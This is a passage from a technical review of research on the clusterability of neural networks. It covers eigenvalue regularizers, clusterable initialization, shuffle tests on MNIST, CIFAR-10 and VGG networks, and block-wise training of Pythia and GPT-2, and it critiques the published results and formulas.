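The penalty needs the derivative of an eigenvalue with respect to each weight. The normalized Laplacian isn't symmetric, but it has the same eigenvalues as a symmetric matrix, Lsym, whose diagonal entries are 1 and whose other entries are −Aij/√(di·dj), where Aij is the edge weight between neurons i and j and di is the degree of neuron i. If λ is an eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix, distinct from all the others, and u is its eigenvector with length 1, the derivative of λ with respect to the matrix is the outer product uuᵀ. In other words, a small change in entry (i, j) changes λ by ui·uj times as much. The chain rule does the rest:

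∂λ/∂w = Σ ui · uj · ∂(Lsym)ij/∂w, summed over all i and j.

A weight w between neurons a and b affects Lsym directly, through the edge between them, and indirectly, through their degrees. If we write fi for ui/√di, the whole sum simplifies to

∂λ/∂w = sign(w) · [(fa − fb)² − λ(fa² + fb²)].

The eigenvector tends to have similar values within a well-connected group and different values across groups. For an edge between groups, the first term dominates and gradient descent shrinks the weight. For an edge within a group, the first term is close to zero, so the bracket is negative and the weight grows. In the running example with diagonal weights of 0.5, the bracket is 0.22 for the diagonal connections and −0.11 for the straight ones, so training on the penalty weakens the diagonal connections between the two chains and strengthens the straight ones within them. When all eight weights are 1,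 the second eigenvalue equals three others and the derivative isn't defined.

The longer formula that Filan and colleagues printed wrongly halves the terms for the indirect effect through the degrees. The same error appears in Filan's thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024). In a graph of two neurons joined by one positive weight w, both degrees equal w, so the off-diagonal entries of Lsym are −1 for any w and their derivative is 0, but the printed formula gives −1/(2w). If the code has the same error, training gives every weight an extra push away from zero whenever the eigenvalue is below 1. The regularizer could still work. In the running example, the brackets become 0.19 and −0.14, so each weight still moves in the right direction.

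The full regularizer adds 0.1 times the sum of the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the loss. It omits the smallest eigenvalue because that is always 0. After every step, the program fixes the norm of each hidden neuron's incoming weights so that training can't improve the score by rescaling neurons.

*Fiedler Regularization* (2020) had already introduced a similar penalty, adding the second eigenvalue of the ordinary Laplacian, D − A, to the loss. Tam and Dunson (2023) developed the method further in *Spectral Gap Regularization of Neural Networks*. They wanted to improve generalization rather than produce readable modules. Because their Laplacian isn't normalized, shrinking all the weights by the same factor lowers the penalty, but it doesn't change the eigenvalues that Filan and colleagues penalize.

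### The experiment

Filan and colleagues tested the regularizer on an MLP with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. They shrank the MNIST images from 28 × 28 pixels to 7 × 7, so the network had 251 neurons and about 12,000 weights, compared with roughly 400,000 weights in their main MLPs. They trained ten networks with the regularizer and ten without. Each network trained for ten epochs (passes through the training images), then for ten more while they pruned 90% of the weights. The table gives averages over ten networks, and the ± figures are the standard deviations of the shuffled copies.

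| Regularizer | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 ± 0.03 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 ± 0.23 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 ± 0.12 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 ± 0.20 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

The regularizer lowered the n-cut by 1.1 without pruning and by 1.6 with it. In pruned networks, a randomly chosen stub leads out of its cluster 46% of the time with the regularizer and 59% without it. The penalty acts on the second to fourth eigenvalues, which by Filan and colleagues' reasoning govern divisions into two to four clusters. It still improves the n-cuts in the table, which are for twelve clusters.

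The relaxed problem may explain why there was still an effect. The sum of the twelve smallest eigenvalues is a lower bound on the twelve-way n-cut. In a graph whose edges only join adjacent layers, the eigenvalues lie symmetrically around 1, so each of these twelve is at most 1. Driving three of them to zero can therefore reduce the bound by up to 3. But the penalty doesn't act on eight other eigenvalues in the sum. Filan and colleagues also don't report n-cuts for two, three or four clusters, where the effect should be strongest.

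### Relative clusterability

Filan and colleagues write that the regularized networks are more clusterable "both in absolute and relative terms", but the relative claim is wrong for networks trained without pruning. Those networks had an average n-cut of 8.93, while their shuffled copies averaged 8.14, more than three standard deviations lower. Only one of the ten regularized networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, compared with two of ten trained without the regularizer.

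The regularizer lowered the n-cut of the networks by 1.1 and that of the shuffled copies by 1.9. The gain therefore came from a change in the mix of large and small weights, not from a better arrangement of them. Training produced weights that are easy to cut almost anywhere, but arranged them less favorably than chance would have. These networks provide no evidence that the regularizer sorted the neurons into meaningful groups.

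Part of the change may be due to the norm correction rather than the penalty. Filan and colleagues describe the correction as a step they take when applying the regularizer, so the comparison networks presumably trained without it. The correction alters the n-cut on its own because it rescales neurons. It also moves the overall scale of the network into the last weight matrix, since no later layer can compensate for rescaling the outputs. A third group of networks, trained with the correction but without the penalty, would show how much of the drop each caused.

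With pruning, the regularized networks do better than their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 5.51 against 6.31. This gap of 0.80 is larger than the unregularized networks' 0.32, and seven regularized networks beat all their shuffles, compared with four unregularized ones. This is the table's best evidence that the penalty improves the arrangement of the weights, but it is not strong. If the regularizer made no difference to how often networks beat all their shuffles, a split at least as uneven as seven against four would occur about 37% of the time by Fisher's exact test. The difference between the average gaps looks more convincing, but the table doesn't show how much individual networks varied.

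### The cost in accuracy

Filan and colleagues write that "little accuracy is lost", which is true without pruning, where accuracy rose slightly from 95.7% to 95.9%. With pruning, it fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. The share of misclassified digits therefore rose by more than half, from 6.6% to 10.4%, on a task that small networks usually handle well. Accuracy on the training images fell by about as much, from 93.0% to 88.8%, so the pruned networks were worse at fitting the data, not just at generalizing from it.

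Pruning lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in the regularized networks and by only 2.3 in the others. One possible reason is that pruning leaves a network with only about 1,200 weights, and if the penalty also discourages connections between groups, the network has fewer ways to combine information from different parts of the image. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

No row of the table shows both advantages that Filan and colleagues claim. The regularized networks that kept their accuracy were less clusterable than their shuffles, and those that were more clusterable than their shuffles lost almost four points of accuracy. A regularization weight other than 0.1 might give a better trade-off, but the paper reports results only for 0.1.

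### Clusterable initialization

The second method changes the initial weights instead of the loss. After the usual random initialization, Filan and colleagues give each hidden neuron one of c tags at random. They multiply the weights between neurons with different tags by β, a number between 0 and 1, and the weights between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1). Then they train the network as usual.

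For MLPs, they used ten tags and a β of 0.6. The initialization multiplies weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. About a tenth of the weights between hidden layers join neurons with the same tag, so the average absolute weight stays the same (0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1). Before training begins, this scaling raises the share of absolute weight between hidden layers that lies within tag groups from about 10% to 46%.

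This initialization needs no eigenvalues and adds almost no computation, so Filan and colleagues could try it on their full-sized MLPs and on two kinds of convolutional networks. The small ones have three convolutional layers of 64 channels each, and the larger ones are a version of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. The next table compares their results, averaged over five networks each, with those for ordinary starting weights. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. The n-cuts for the VGG networks come from Filan's thesis.

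| Network and data | Pruned | n-cut, ordinary start | n-cut, clusterable start | Shuffles of the clusterable networks | Test accuracy, ordinary and clusterable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | No | 10.02 | 8.72 | 10.07 | 98.0%, 97.9% |
| MLP, MNIST | Yes | 8.88 | 5.75 | 9.20 | 98.4%, 98.3% |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | No | 9.88 | 8.75 | 10.02 | 89.1%, 89.2% |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 8.69 | 6.27 | 9.07 | 89.4%, 89.3% |
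| Small CNN, MNIST | No | 10.69 | 10.53 | 10.66 | 99.2%, 99.1% |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Yes | 10.46 | 10.15 | 10.00 | 99.3%, 99.3% |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | No | 10.64 | 10.57 | 10.66 | 92.2%, 92.1% |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10.38 | 10.36 | 10.03 | 92.2%, 92.3% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | No | 8.19 | 8.21 | 3.91 | 88.2%, 89.8% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 8.13 | 8.21 | 3.58 | 90.9%, 90.2% |

In MLPs the method worked far better than the regularizer. The pruned MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 5.75, about ninety standard deviations below the 9.20 average of their shuffled copies. Every MLP had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies, and accuracy barely changed. Shuffled copies of ordinary networks averaged 9.18, so the method had hardly changed the mix of weights. The whole gain came from how the weights were arranged, which is the ideal result on the shuffle test.

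But the tags cannot reflect anything about digits or clothes, because Filan and colleagues assigned them at random before the networks had seen any data. The simplest explanation for the low n-cut is that training left much of the initial pattern in place. Pruning then probably sharpened the pattern, because it usually deletes the weights closest to zero, and weights between different tags started out almost eight times smaller, on average, than weights within a tag. Pruning also keeps a tenth of the weights, which happens to be about the fraction of weights between hidden layers that lie within a tag.

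This shows a limit of the shuffle test, which does not distinguish structure that arose because it helps with the task from structure that someone put there. A normally trained network starts from random weights, which contain no such structure, so passing the test suggests that learning produced it. If a researcher builds the structure into the starting weights, passing mostly confirms that it is still there.

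The clusters could still be useful, since each ready-made group may have taken on a different function during training. Filan and colleagues did not test for this or report whether the clusters the algorithm found match the tags. Filan closes this part of his thesis by acknowledging that he has yet to show "any functional relevance" of clusterability.

### Convolutional networks and larger scales

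Clusterable initialization had little effect on the convolutional networks. It lowered the n-cut of the small networks by at most about 0.3. All ten small networks trained without pruning had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, though only by about 0.1 on average, while none of those trained with pruning did. The VGG networks ended up with slightly higher n-cuts than those with ordinary starting weights, and their shuffles had n-cuts less than half as high.

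The comparison with MLPs isn't quite fair, because Filan and colleagues used a β of 0.8 for the convolutional networks. That makes weights within a tag 3.5 times as large, relative to the other weights, as they would otherwise have been, compared with 7.7 times in the MLPs. A weaker bias at initialization would lead to a weaker pattern after training even if both architectures responded the same way.

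It doesn't explain the whole result. The graph of a small convolutional network contains only tagged channels, and at the start 28% of its edge weight lies within the tag groups. Splitting two of the ten groups in half to get twelve clusters gives an n-cut of about 9.2. After training on MNIST, the n-cut was 10.53, even though the algorithm could choose other clusters. Training therefore seems to have erased much of the pattern, whereas a good part of it survived in the MLPs. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

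Filan and colleagues conclude that they failed to make convolutional networks clusterable "by initialization or regularization". They give no figures for the eigenvalue penalty in such networks, so it is hard to say how thoroughly they tried it. The only published test of the penalty used 7 × 7 images. They chose such a small network because calculating eigenvalues took a lot of computation, but they add in a footnote that most of this computation was due to a coding problem, which they noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. Filan's thesis, three years later, contains the same experiment and no larger one.

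Tam and Dunson also find it too slow to compute eigenvalues directly, so they replace the second eigenvalue with zᵀLz for a suitable test vector z. This value is never smaller than the eigenvalue and is close to it when z is close to the true eigenvector. The resulting penalty is the absolute value of each weight multiplied by the squared difference between the values of z at the weight's two ends, so each training step needs only a weighted sum. A similar approximation for the normalized Laplacian could make the regularizer practical for larger networks, though it would not make the resulting clusters more meaningful.

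## Lowering the score while accuracy holds

If networks needed clusters to do their tasks well, lowering their clusterability should reduce their accuracy. Filan and colleagues published relevant figures, although they weren't trying to lower the score. They trained networks with an L1 penalty (on the sum of the weights' absolute values) or an L2 penalty (on the sum of their squares) and measured the n-cut before and after pruning. Some of these networks were about as hard to divide as untrained ones, and many were harder to divide than random arrangements of their own weights, yet most lost almost no accuracy.

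### L1, L2 and pruning

Each row of the table averages five networks. The figures in brackets are the average n-cuts of the shuffled copies. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is included for comparison.

| Network and data | Regularization | n-cut before pruning | n-cut after pruning | Test accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | None | 10.02 (10.17) | 8.88 (9.18) | 98.0%, 98.4% |
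| MLP, MNIST | L1 | 9.06 (6.50) | 10.06 (2.72) | 97.9%, 98.1% |
| MLP, MNIST | L2 | 9.64 (9.39) | 8.34 (8.60) | 98.0%, 98.2% |
| Small CNN, MNIST | None | 10.69 (10.67) | 10.46 (10.03) | 99.2%, 99.3% |
| Small CNN, MNIST | L1 | 10.31 (5.30) | 9.31 (3.05) | 99.1%, 99.1% |
| Small CNN, MNIST | L2 | 8.05 (10.25) | 10.75 (9.76) | 99.1%, 99.2% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | None | 8.19 (3.82) | 8.13 (3.60) | 88.2%, 90.9% |
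| VGG, CIFAR-10 | L1 | 5.29 (2.07) | 4.70 (0.74) | 87.1%, 88.1% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | L2 | 8.55 (2.10) | 8.70 (1.73) | 89.9%, 90.8% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 8.84 (8.28) | 6.34 (7.98) | 89.6%, 90.5% |

Pruning normally makes an MLP more clusterable, but with the L1 penalty it made the networks less clusterable, raising the n-cut from 9.06 to 10.06, close to the 10.2 to 10.4 of untrained networks. A randomly chosen stub leads out of its cluster 84% of the time in these networks, compared with 74% in pruned networks trained without the penalty. Their accuracy on MNIST differs by 0.3 percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST, pruned networks had an n-cut of 9.94 and an accuracy of 88.7% with the penalty, compared with 8.69 and 89.4% without it. The MLPs with clusterable starting weights had reached an n-cut of 5.75 on MNIST at 98.3% accuracy, so the score can vary widely with little change in accuracy.

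The VGG networks show the same pattern. After pruning, those with the L2 penalty had an n-cut of 8.70, slightly above the 8.45 to 8.63 of untrained networks, and those with dropout had 6.34. Accuracy was 90.8% with the L2 penalty and 90.5% with dropout. The L1 penalty produced the lowest n-cuts, but these networks were still far less clusterable than their shuffles, and they were almost three points less accurate than networks without a penalty.

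In the small convolutional network, pruning reversed the result of the shuffle test. With the L2 penalty, all five MNIST networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles before pruning, and none did afterwards. The same happened on Fashion-MNIST. Before pruning, the n-cut was 9.30, compared with 10.58 for the shuffles. After pruning, it was 10.45, compared with 9.98 for the shuffles, while accuracy stayed at 92.3%.

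Filan and colleagues don't explain this reversal. One possible explanation is that the L2 penalty leaves many channels idle, with weights close to zero. Suppose a network has three layers of 64 channels, and half the channels in each layer are active. The weights between active channels are 1 and all other weights are 0.001. This network has no modules before or after pruning. Before pruning, though, separating the active channels from the idle ones gives an n-cut of about 0.5, lower than random arrangements of these weights would give. Pruning deletes the tiny weights, which removes the idle channels from the graph. Each remaining channel is connected to every other remaining channel in adjacent layers, and no division into two clusters has an n-cut below 1.

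An L1 penalty doesn't always make pruned MLPs less clusterable. Filan and colleagues also trained MLPs to compute 512 polynomials of two numbers. With the L1 penalty and pruning, the n-cut was 6.67, compared with 8.47 for the shuffles and 8.01 for pruned networks without the penalty. But the test loss was eight times as high.

Networks can also be less clusterable than their shuffled copies when trained without a penalty. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes ten pruned MLPs trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization, five of which were less clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled copies. Their average accuracy was 41.5%, compared with 42.2% for similar networks trained with dropout, nine of which were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies.

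### Why shuffles of uneven weights mislead

Most of the gap between 10.06 and 2.72 probably comes from the shuffled copies, so it is weaker evidence that the L1 networks are entangled than it looks. An L1 penalty pushes most weights close to zero and leaves a few large ones. In a trained network, the large weights have to join up into paths from the inputs to the outputs. Shuffling breaks those paths into fragments that are easy to cut apart.

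For example, a network could have four hidden layers of 256 neurons, of which only ten per layer have nonzero weights (ignoring the inputs and outputs). Each of these ten connects to all ten in the next layer with weight 1. The 40 neurons form a single dense block whose twelve smallest eigenvalues sum to 10.5, so its n-cut for twelve clusters is at least 10.5.

Shuffling scatters the 100 non-zero weights of each matrix over 65,536 positions. Most neurons receive none, and about 80 of the 300 connections each join two neurons that have no other connections. Making eleven of these pairs separate clusters gives an n-cut of 0. The shuffled copy is useless, since only about 15 paths lead from the first layer to the last, compared with 10,000 in the original. In real L1 networks, many of the small weights are probably not exactly zero, so the fragments would stay loosely attached. This would explain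 why the average is 2.72 instead of 0.

These copies would score well for the same reason as the L2 networks with detached groups that Filan and colleagues discarded, but Filan and colleagues don't describe checking the shuffled networks for detached groups. A fairer test would also keep each neuron's total weight fixed. In the example, only one arrangement of the weights satisfies that rule, so the network would score the same as its copies.

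The n-cut itself rose from 8.88 to 10.06. This rise is better evidence that the penalty made the networks less clusterable, because it doesn't depend on shuffles. But the n-cut also depends on the number of neurons in the graph, and pruning may leave different numbers in the two graphs.

### Lowering the score on purpose

These results are all side effects of methods with other purposes. No published experiment seems to have reversed the sign of a clusterability regularizer to see how far the score can fall before accuracy drops. Researchers have run this kind of experiment on class selectivity, which measures how strongly a neuron prefers one class of input.

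The closest work builds poorly clusterable networks by design. *Deep Expander Networks* (2017) fixes the connections of each layer before training, using a random graph in which every neuron on one side has the same small number of connections. Such graphs are usually expanders, which have few edges but can't be split into two large parts without cutting many of them. Bourely, Boueri and Choromonski (2017), in *Sparse Neural Network Topologies*, found that the accuracy of sparse networks depended on expander-like properties of their connections rather than their number. According to *Graph Expansion in Pruned Recurrent Neural Network Layers Preserve Performance* (2024), pruned recurrent networks that are still expanders keep the accuracy of the unpruned network. Being hard to cut may therefore help a sparse network, whereas Tam and Dunson tried to improve generalization by making networks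 easier to cut.

*CoNNect* (2025) is a regularizer that rewards connections between the input and output layers during pruning. Two entirely separate chains also connect inputs to outputs, so rewarding these connections isn't the same as penalizing clusterability.

A reversed regularizer could lower measured clusterability without making the computation any more entangled. In the running example with only straight connections, each hidden neuron can be replaced by two copies that both receive the original input with weight 1. Each copy connects to the original neuron's output with weight 0.5. One copy also connects to the other output with weight +0.5, and the second copy does so with weight −0.5, so these two contributions always cancel. The network still computes the same function, but C for the second matrix falls from 1 to 0.5, and the lowest n-cut for two clusters rises from 0 to 0.5.

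### Rotating the hidden layer

If a layer is linear, the score can fall without any extra neurons. Remove the ReLUs from the running example and keep only the straight connections, so that y1 = x1 and y2 = x2. Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees:

h1 = (x1 − x2)/√2 and h2 = (x1 + x2)/√2.

Rotating back on the way out recovers the original outputs:

y1 = (h1 + h2)/√2 = x1 and y2 = (h2 − h1)/√2 = x2.

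All eight weights now have an absolute value of about 0.71. The n-cut doesn't depend on signs or overall scale, so it is the same as when all eight weights were 1. The n-cut has risen from 0 to 1, and C has fallen from 1 to 0.5 in both matrices. The two computations are as independent as before, since changing x1 still has no effect on y2, but each now uses a direction in the hidden layer that doesn't line up with a single neuron.

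ReLUs prevent this, because each acts on a single neuron. With ReLUs in the hidden layer, the original network maps the inputs (1, 2) to the outputs (1, 2). In the rotated network h1 is negative, so its ReLU outputs 0, and both of the network's outputs become 1.5. The only changes of coordinates that a ReLU layer always allows are reordering its neurons and rescaling them by positive factors.

The layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads through a weight matrix and adds its results to. No ReLU acts on the stream directly, so the model's predictions stay the same if every matrix that writes to the stream includes a rotation and every matrix that reads from it includes the reverse rotation. The rotation first requires moving the normalization steps' separate scaling factors for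 each coordinate into the neighbouring weights, along with the subtraction of the mean where there is one. The MLP matrices that Golechha and colleagues clustered in GPT-2 and Pythia have the residual stream on one side, so a rotation can raise or lower their C without changing what the model does.

Weight decay wouldn't favour either version of the linear example, because the sum of the squared weights is 4 in both. An L1 penalty would favour the unrotated version, because the rotation raises the sum of absolute values from 4 to about 5.7. Lange et al. expected weight decay to have little effect on modularity because rotations don't change the sum of squares. But in their 249 MNIST networks, weight decay raised a modularity score based on activations and gradients. The prediction may have failed because the networks used ReLUs, so rotating a hidden layer would generally change the network's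 output.

### Looking for modules in other directions

A ReLU or similar function prevents anyone from rewriting a network in rotated coordinates, but an analyst can still look at its activations in those coordinates. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, did this to find modules that aren't groups of neurons. They split a layer's activations into one part for each of two functions and a remainder, after applying one of three kinds of transformation:

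- a permutation, which only regroups the neurons
- a rotation
- an invertible linear map, which can also stretch and shear the space, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches.

Their clearest tests used recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry hidden activations forward. For each pair of tasks, they trained the transformation so that a simple linear readout could perform each task from its own part. They then ran the network on new trials, set one part to zero at every step, transformed the activations back and measured accuracy on both tasks. Their index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, with negative results counted as 0. A perfect separation would score close to 1.

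| Network and pair of tasks | Groups of neurons | Rotation | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus network, two unrelated tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh network, two unrelated tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh network, motion and colour decisions | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. The two unrelated tasks were responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In the tanh network, no grouping of neurons separated the two tasks well. An optimized permutation reached only 0.08, whereas a rotation reached 0.37.

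In the motion and colour networks, zeroing the motion part lowered accuracy on motion from 87.2% to 50.8%, about chance, but lowered accuracy on colour only to 83.6%. Zeroing the colour part instead lowered accuracy mainly on colour. A rotation wasn't enough to separate the two functions here, so they occupy different directions that aren't at right angles.

A flexible enough map might create a separation that the network doesn't have. Saha and colleagues tested this with random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts as the trained ones. These scored about 0.001 on the motion and colour networks. Maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. For pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, the best result in any setting was 0.05. These controls make it unlikely that the method creates the modules it finds, although the figures of 0.70 and 0.47 for invertible maps are also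 the best from all the settings tried.

The evidence from image and language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style separate "under subspace ablation" in vision models, but they describe no ablation of these models. They measured how strongly activations correlate among images with the same style or content, tested retrieval of similar inputs, and used the separate parts to predict brain activity. In the image classifier Swin-Base, they compared an image's nearest neighbours in the style part with its nearest neighbours in the content part. The style neighbours shared the image's style 16 times as often as the content neighbours after an invertible map, 7 times as often after a rotation and 1.1 times as often after a permutation. This shows where the information is, but not whether the model uses it separately. In the motion and colour networks,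 removing the single direction that best predicted motion or colour changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Saha and colleagues didn't compute an n-cut or C for any of these networks, so we can only infer how their modules relate to clusterability. Both scores are based on dividing a network's neurons into groups, which corresponds to the permutation level, where the tanh networks showed almost no separation. A network can therefore score poorly and still have functions that can be switched off separately. But to find those functions, Saha and colleagues had to name two of them in advance and train a map to separate them, whereas a clustering algorithm needs only the weights.

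## Training weight matrices into separate blocks, up to language models

The most direct way to raise clusterability is to assign neurons to clusters and then reward weights within clusters over weights between them. Golechha and colleagues trained image classifiers, a small arithmetic model and several language models this way, raising C above 0.94 in a language model and to 0.99 in image classifiers. The loss in performance is less well documented.

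### The enmeshment loss and the clusterability loss

In the 2024 version, Golechha and colleagues trained a network normally for one epoch, used spectral clustering to split a layer into four clusters, and then trained for ten more epochs with an "enmeshment loss" added to the task loss. A weight matrix connects two sets of neurons, inputs and outputs, so they adapted the spectral clustering of Filan and colleagues. They divided each entry by the square roots of its row and column totals, used a singular value decomposition to get coordinates for the neurons, and ran k-means separately on each set.

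The procedure as printed omits a step to match cluster numbers between separate k-means runs. K-means numbers its groups arbitrarily, so two runs can give different numbers to groups that belong together. The score counts a weight as internal only if the neurons at both ends have the same cluster number. In the running example with only straight connections, C is therefore 0 instead of 1 if the runs number the two chains in opposite orders. Unless the code matches the numbers afterwards, the published scores of ordinary networks may be too low, including the 0.6 for two clusters on CIFAR-10.

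The following year, *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*) changed the score by squaring the weights and renamed the term the "clusterability loss". When several matrices are clustered, the block scores are added up and λ times the total is subtracted from the task loss. The paper prints the formula once with a plus sign, which would penalize clusterability if the term were C itself, but the high scores show that training rewarded it. It gives λ as 40 in the text and 20 in the list of settings, and reports stable results across various values of λ.

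The derivative of C shows what the loss does to each weight. If the squared weights of a matrix sum to S, then

∂C/∂w = 2w(1 − C)/S for a weight inside a cluster, and
∂C/∂w = −2wC/S for a weight between clusters.

In the running example, where all four weights of the matrix equal 1, the derivative of C is 0.25 for the straight connections and −0.25 for the diagonal ones. Once the diagonal weights have shrunk to 0.1, C is 0.99 and the derivatives are about 0.01 and −0.1. The regularizer then acts almost entirely on the connections between clusters. The derivative for these connections shrinks with the weight, so under plain gradient descent the weight approaches zero without reaching it. Golechha and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that rescales every step, so the weights in their runs shrink at a different rate.

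The incentive to raise C is large compared with the task loss. A classifier that guesses among ten classes has an average task loss of about 2.3. With four clusters and a λ of 20, raising C from 0.25 to 0.99 lowers the total loss by 14.8 for a single matrix. A rise in C is therefore unsurprising, and how much performance the network keeps is more informative.

### Why the choice of clusters made no difference

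Golechha and colleagues also tried clustering by gradients instead of weights. They grouped neurons by the average cosine similarity of their gradients, reasoning that weights that change together during training probably belong to the same circuit. This gave slightly higher scores at the start, but the advantage disappeared once they trained with the clusterability loss. They therefore stopped searching for good clusters and cut each layer into contiguous blocks of equal size. In a layer of 64 neurons with four clusters, neurons 1 to 16 form one block, 17 to 32 the next, and so on. Delaying the loss made no difference either, so in most runs they applied it from the first step.

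Arbitrary blocks work in a network trained from scratch because the neurons in a hidden layer are interchangeable before training. Their starting weights are random draws from the same distribution, so swapping two neurons gives an equally likely network. No division into equal-sized groups is therefore better than another on average, and training can build the structure the task requires within whichever blocks were chosen.

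The symmetry doesn't extend to a pretrained language model. Its neurons already have particular connections, and arbitrary block boundaries cut through many of them. Fine-tuning then has to weaken those connections and make up for the loss inside the blocks. The high scores on language models show that the regularizer can force this change, but the choice of blocks can still affect how much the change hurts performance.

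In either case, the researcher imposes the partition. A C of 0.99 on blocks chosen beforehand shows only that training fitted the weights to those blocks, much as the low n-cuts after clusterable initialization mostly reflected random tags. The score also cannot be used to determine the right number of clusters. Pythia-70m, a small language model, reached at least 0.946 with two, four, five, six and eight clusters, and its computation is unlikely to divide naturally in all five ways.

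*CORTEX* (2026) describes a method for language models that learns the grouping from data. It divides the trainable matrices into groups of parameters and uses the gradients from texts in different domains to learn how strongly each group belongs to each module. Parameters therefore end up together because they matter for the same kind of text. The method still needs a way to define the domains, but its module boundaries contain information about the task, which the boundaries of contiguous blocks do not.

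### Leaving the connections out

If the blocks are fixed in advance and any blocks will do, it is simpler to omit all connections between clusters and train a block-diagonal layer. Its C is exactly 1 from the start, there is no λ to tune, and rescaling neurons cannot create a misleading score. Splitting a 64 × 64 matrix into four equal blocks also cuts the number of weights to a quarter, from 4,096 to 1,024.

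The clusterability loss has two possible advantages. It can be applied to an existing dense model, and it can leave a few connections between clusters if the task needs them. How many survive depends on λ. With a λ of 20, moving C from 0.99 to 1 lowers the loss by another 0.2, so the last connections survive only if removing them would raise the task loss by more than 0.2. Golechha and colleagues compared their clustered models with models trained without the loss. A third group of block-diagonal models of the same size would show whether gradual separation achieves anything that separation by design doesn't.

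Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, measured how much built-in separation raises the loss of a language model with 29 million parameters. They split the residual stream into one part that attention updates and another that the feed-forward layers update. They also limited how much information the attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention layer) could exchange. Fully independent heads raised the validation loss by 8% compared with a dense model. Allowing heads to pass each other scaled copies of their signals, while keeping the structure within each head, reduced the increase to 2.5%. These results come from a different kind of separation, so they don't predict how much splitting MLP matrices would raise the loss. But they suggest that complete separation makes language models perform worse, and that a little communication between the parts can reverse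 most of that effect.

### Image classifiers

The MNIST network is an MLP with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The CIFAR-10 network has one convolutional layer with 16 channels, followed by two hidden layers of 64 neurons and an output layer. Both reached a score of 0.99 with four clusters after ten epochs of training with the enmeshment loss. Golechha and colleagues report that both networks performed about as well as the original models.

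In the CIFAR-10 network, the clustered matrix connects the two hidden layers and contains 4,096 of the network's roughly 267,000 weights, or 1.5%. Almost all the other weights are in the matrix between the convolutional features and the first hidden layer, which the score doesn't cover. Removing every connection between clusters would delete only about 1.1% of the network's weights.

If C reached 1 for this matrix, each block of 16 neurons in the first hidden layer would feed only its own block in the second. The classifier would become four small networks that read the same convolutional features and add up their scores for each class. Each would have access to the whole image, and the output layer could combine their outputs freely. This is a mild restriction, so it would not be surprising if accuracy barely fell. That result would be little evidence of what happens when a network's clusters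 must stay separate all the way from input to output.

The evidence on accuracy is also limited. The 2024 paper does not compare the accuracy of the same network trained with and without the loss. It reports that the clustered CIFAR-10 model is more than 95% accurate on every class. This is probably accuracy on the training images, since the much deeper VGG networks of Filan and colleagues reached only 88% to 91% on the CIFAR-10 test set. If so, the result shows that the clustered network can fit its training data, but not that it generalizes as well as an ordinary network.

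### A transformer that adds

Modular addition is a cleaner test. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and Golechha and colleagues list 30% of them as training data, leaving the rest to test whether the network has learned the rule. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and a 128-dimensional residual stream for 200 epochs. It solved the task completely, with low training and test losses, and every component became completely clusterable.

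This is the strongest result for the method because it includes attention and checks performance on unseen examples. However, the transformer cannot have split into separate networks, because separate networks could not add two numbers from different clusters. So either some matrix combines the clusters, or the clusters don't line up from one matrix to the next.

Modular addition may also be unusually easy to divide among blocks. Transformers can learn it by representing numbers as sine and cosine waves of several frequencies and adding up evidence for each answer. Golechha and colleagues found similar waves in their clustered model. Different blocks could in principle handle different frequencies, as long as the final step adds their results. Few tasks are known to divide this neatly, and predicting the next word of a text probably does not.

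### Pythia and GPT-2

Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models on a subset of Wikipedia text. They clustered only the MLP input and output matrices and left the clustering of attention heads to future work.

The table gives C for Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million parameters, before and after two epochs of fine-tuning. The last column is estimated from C.

| Clusters | Chance level | C before | C after | Absolute weight still between clusters |
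|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 | about 12% |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 | about 25% |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 | about 28% |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 | about 33% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 | about 39% |

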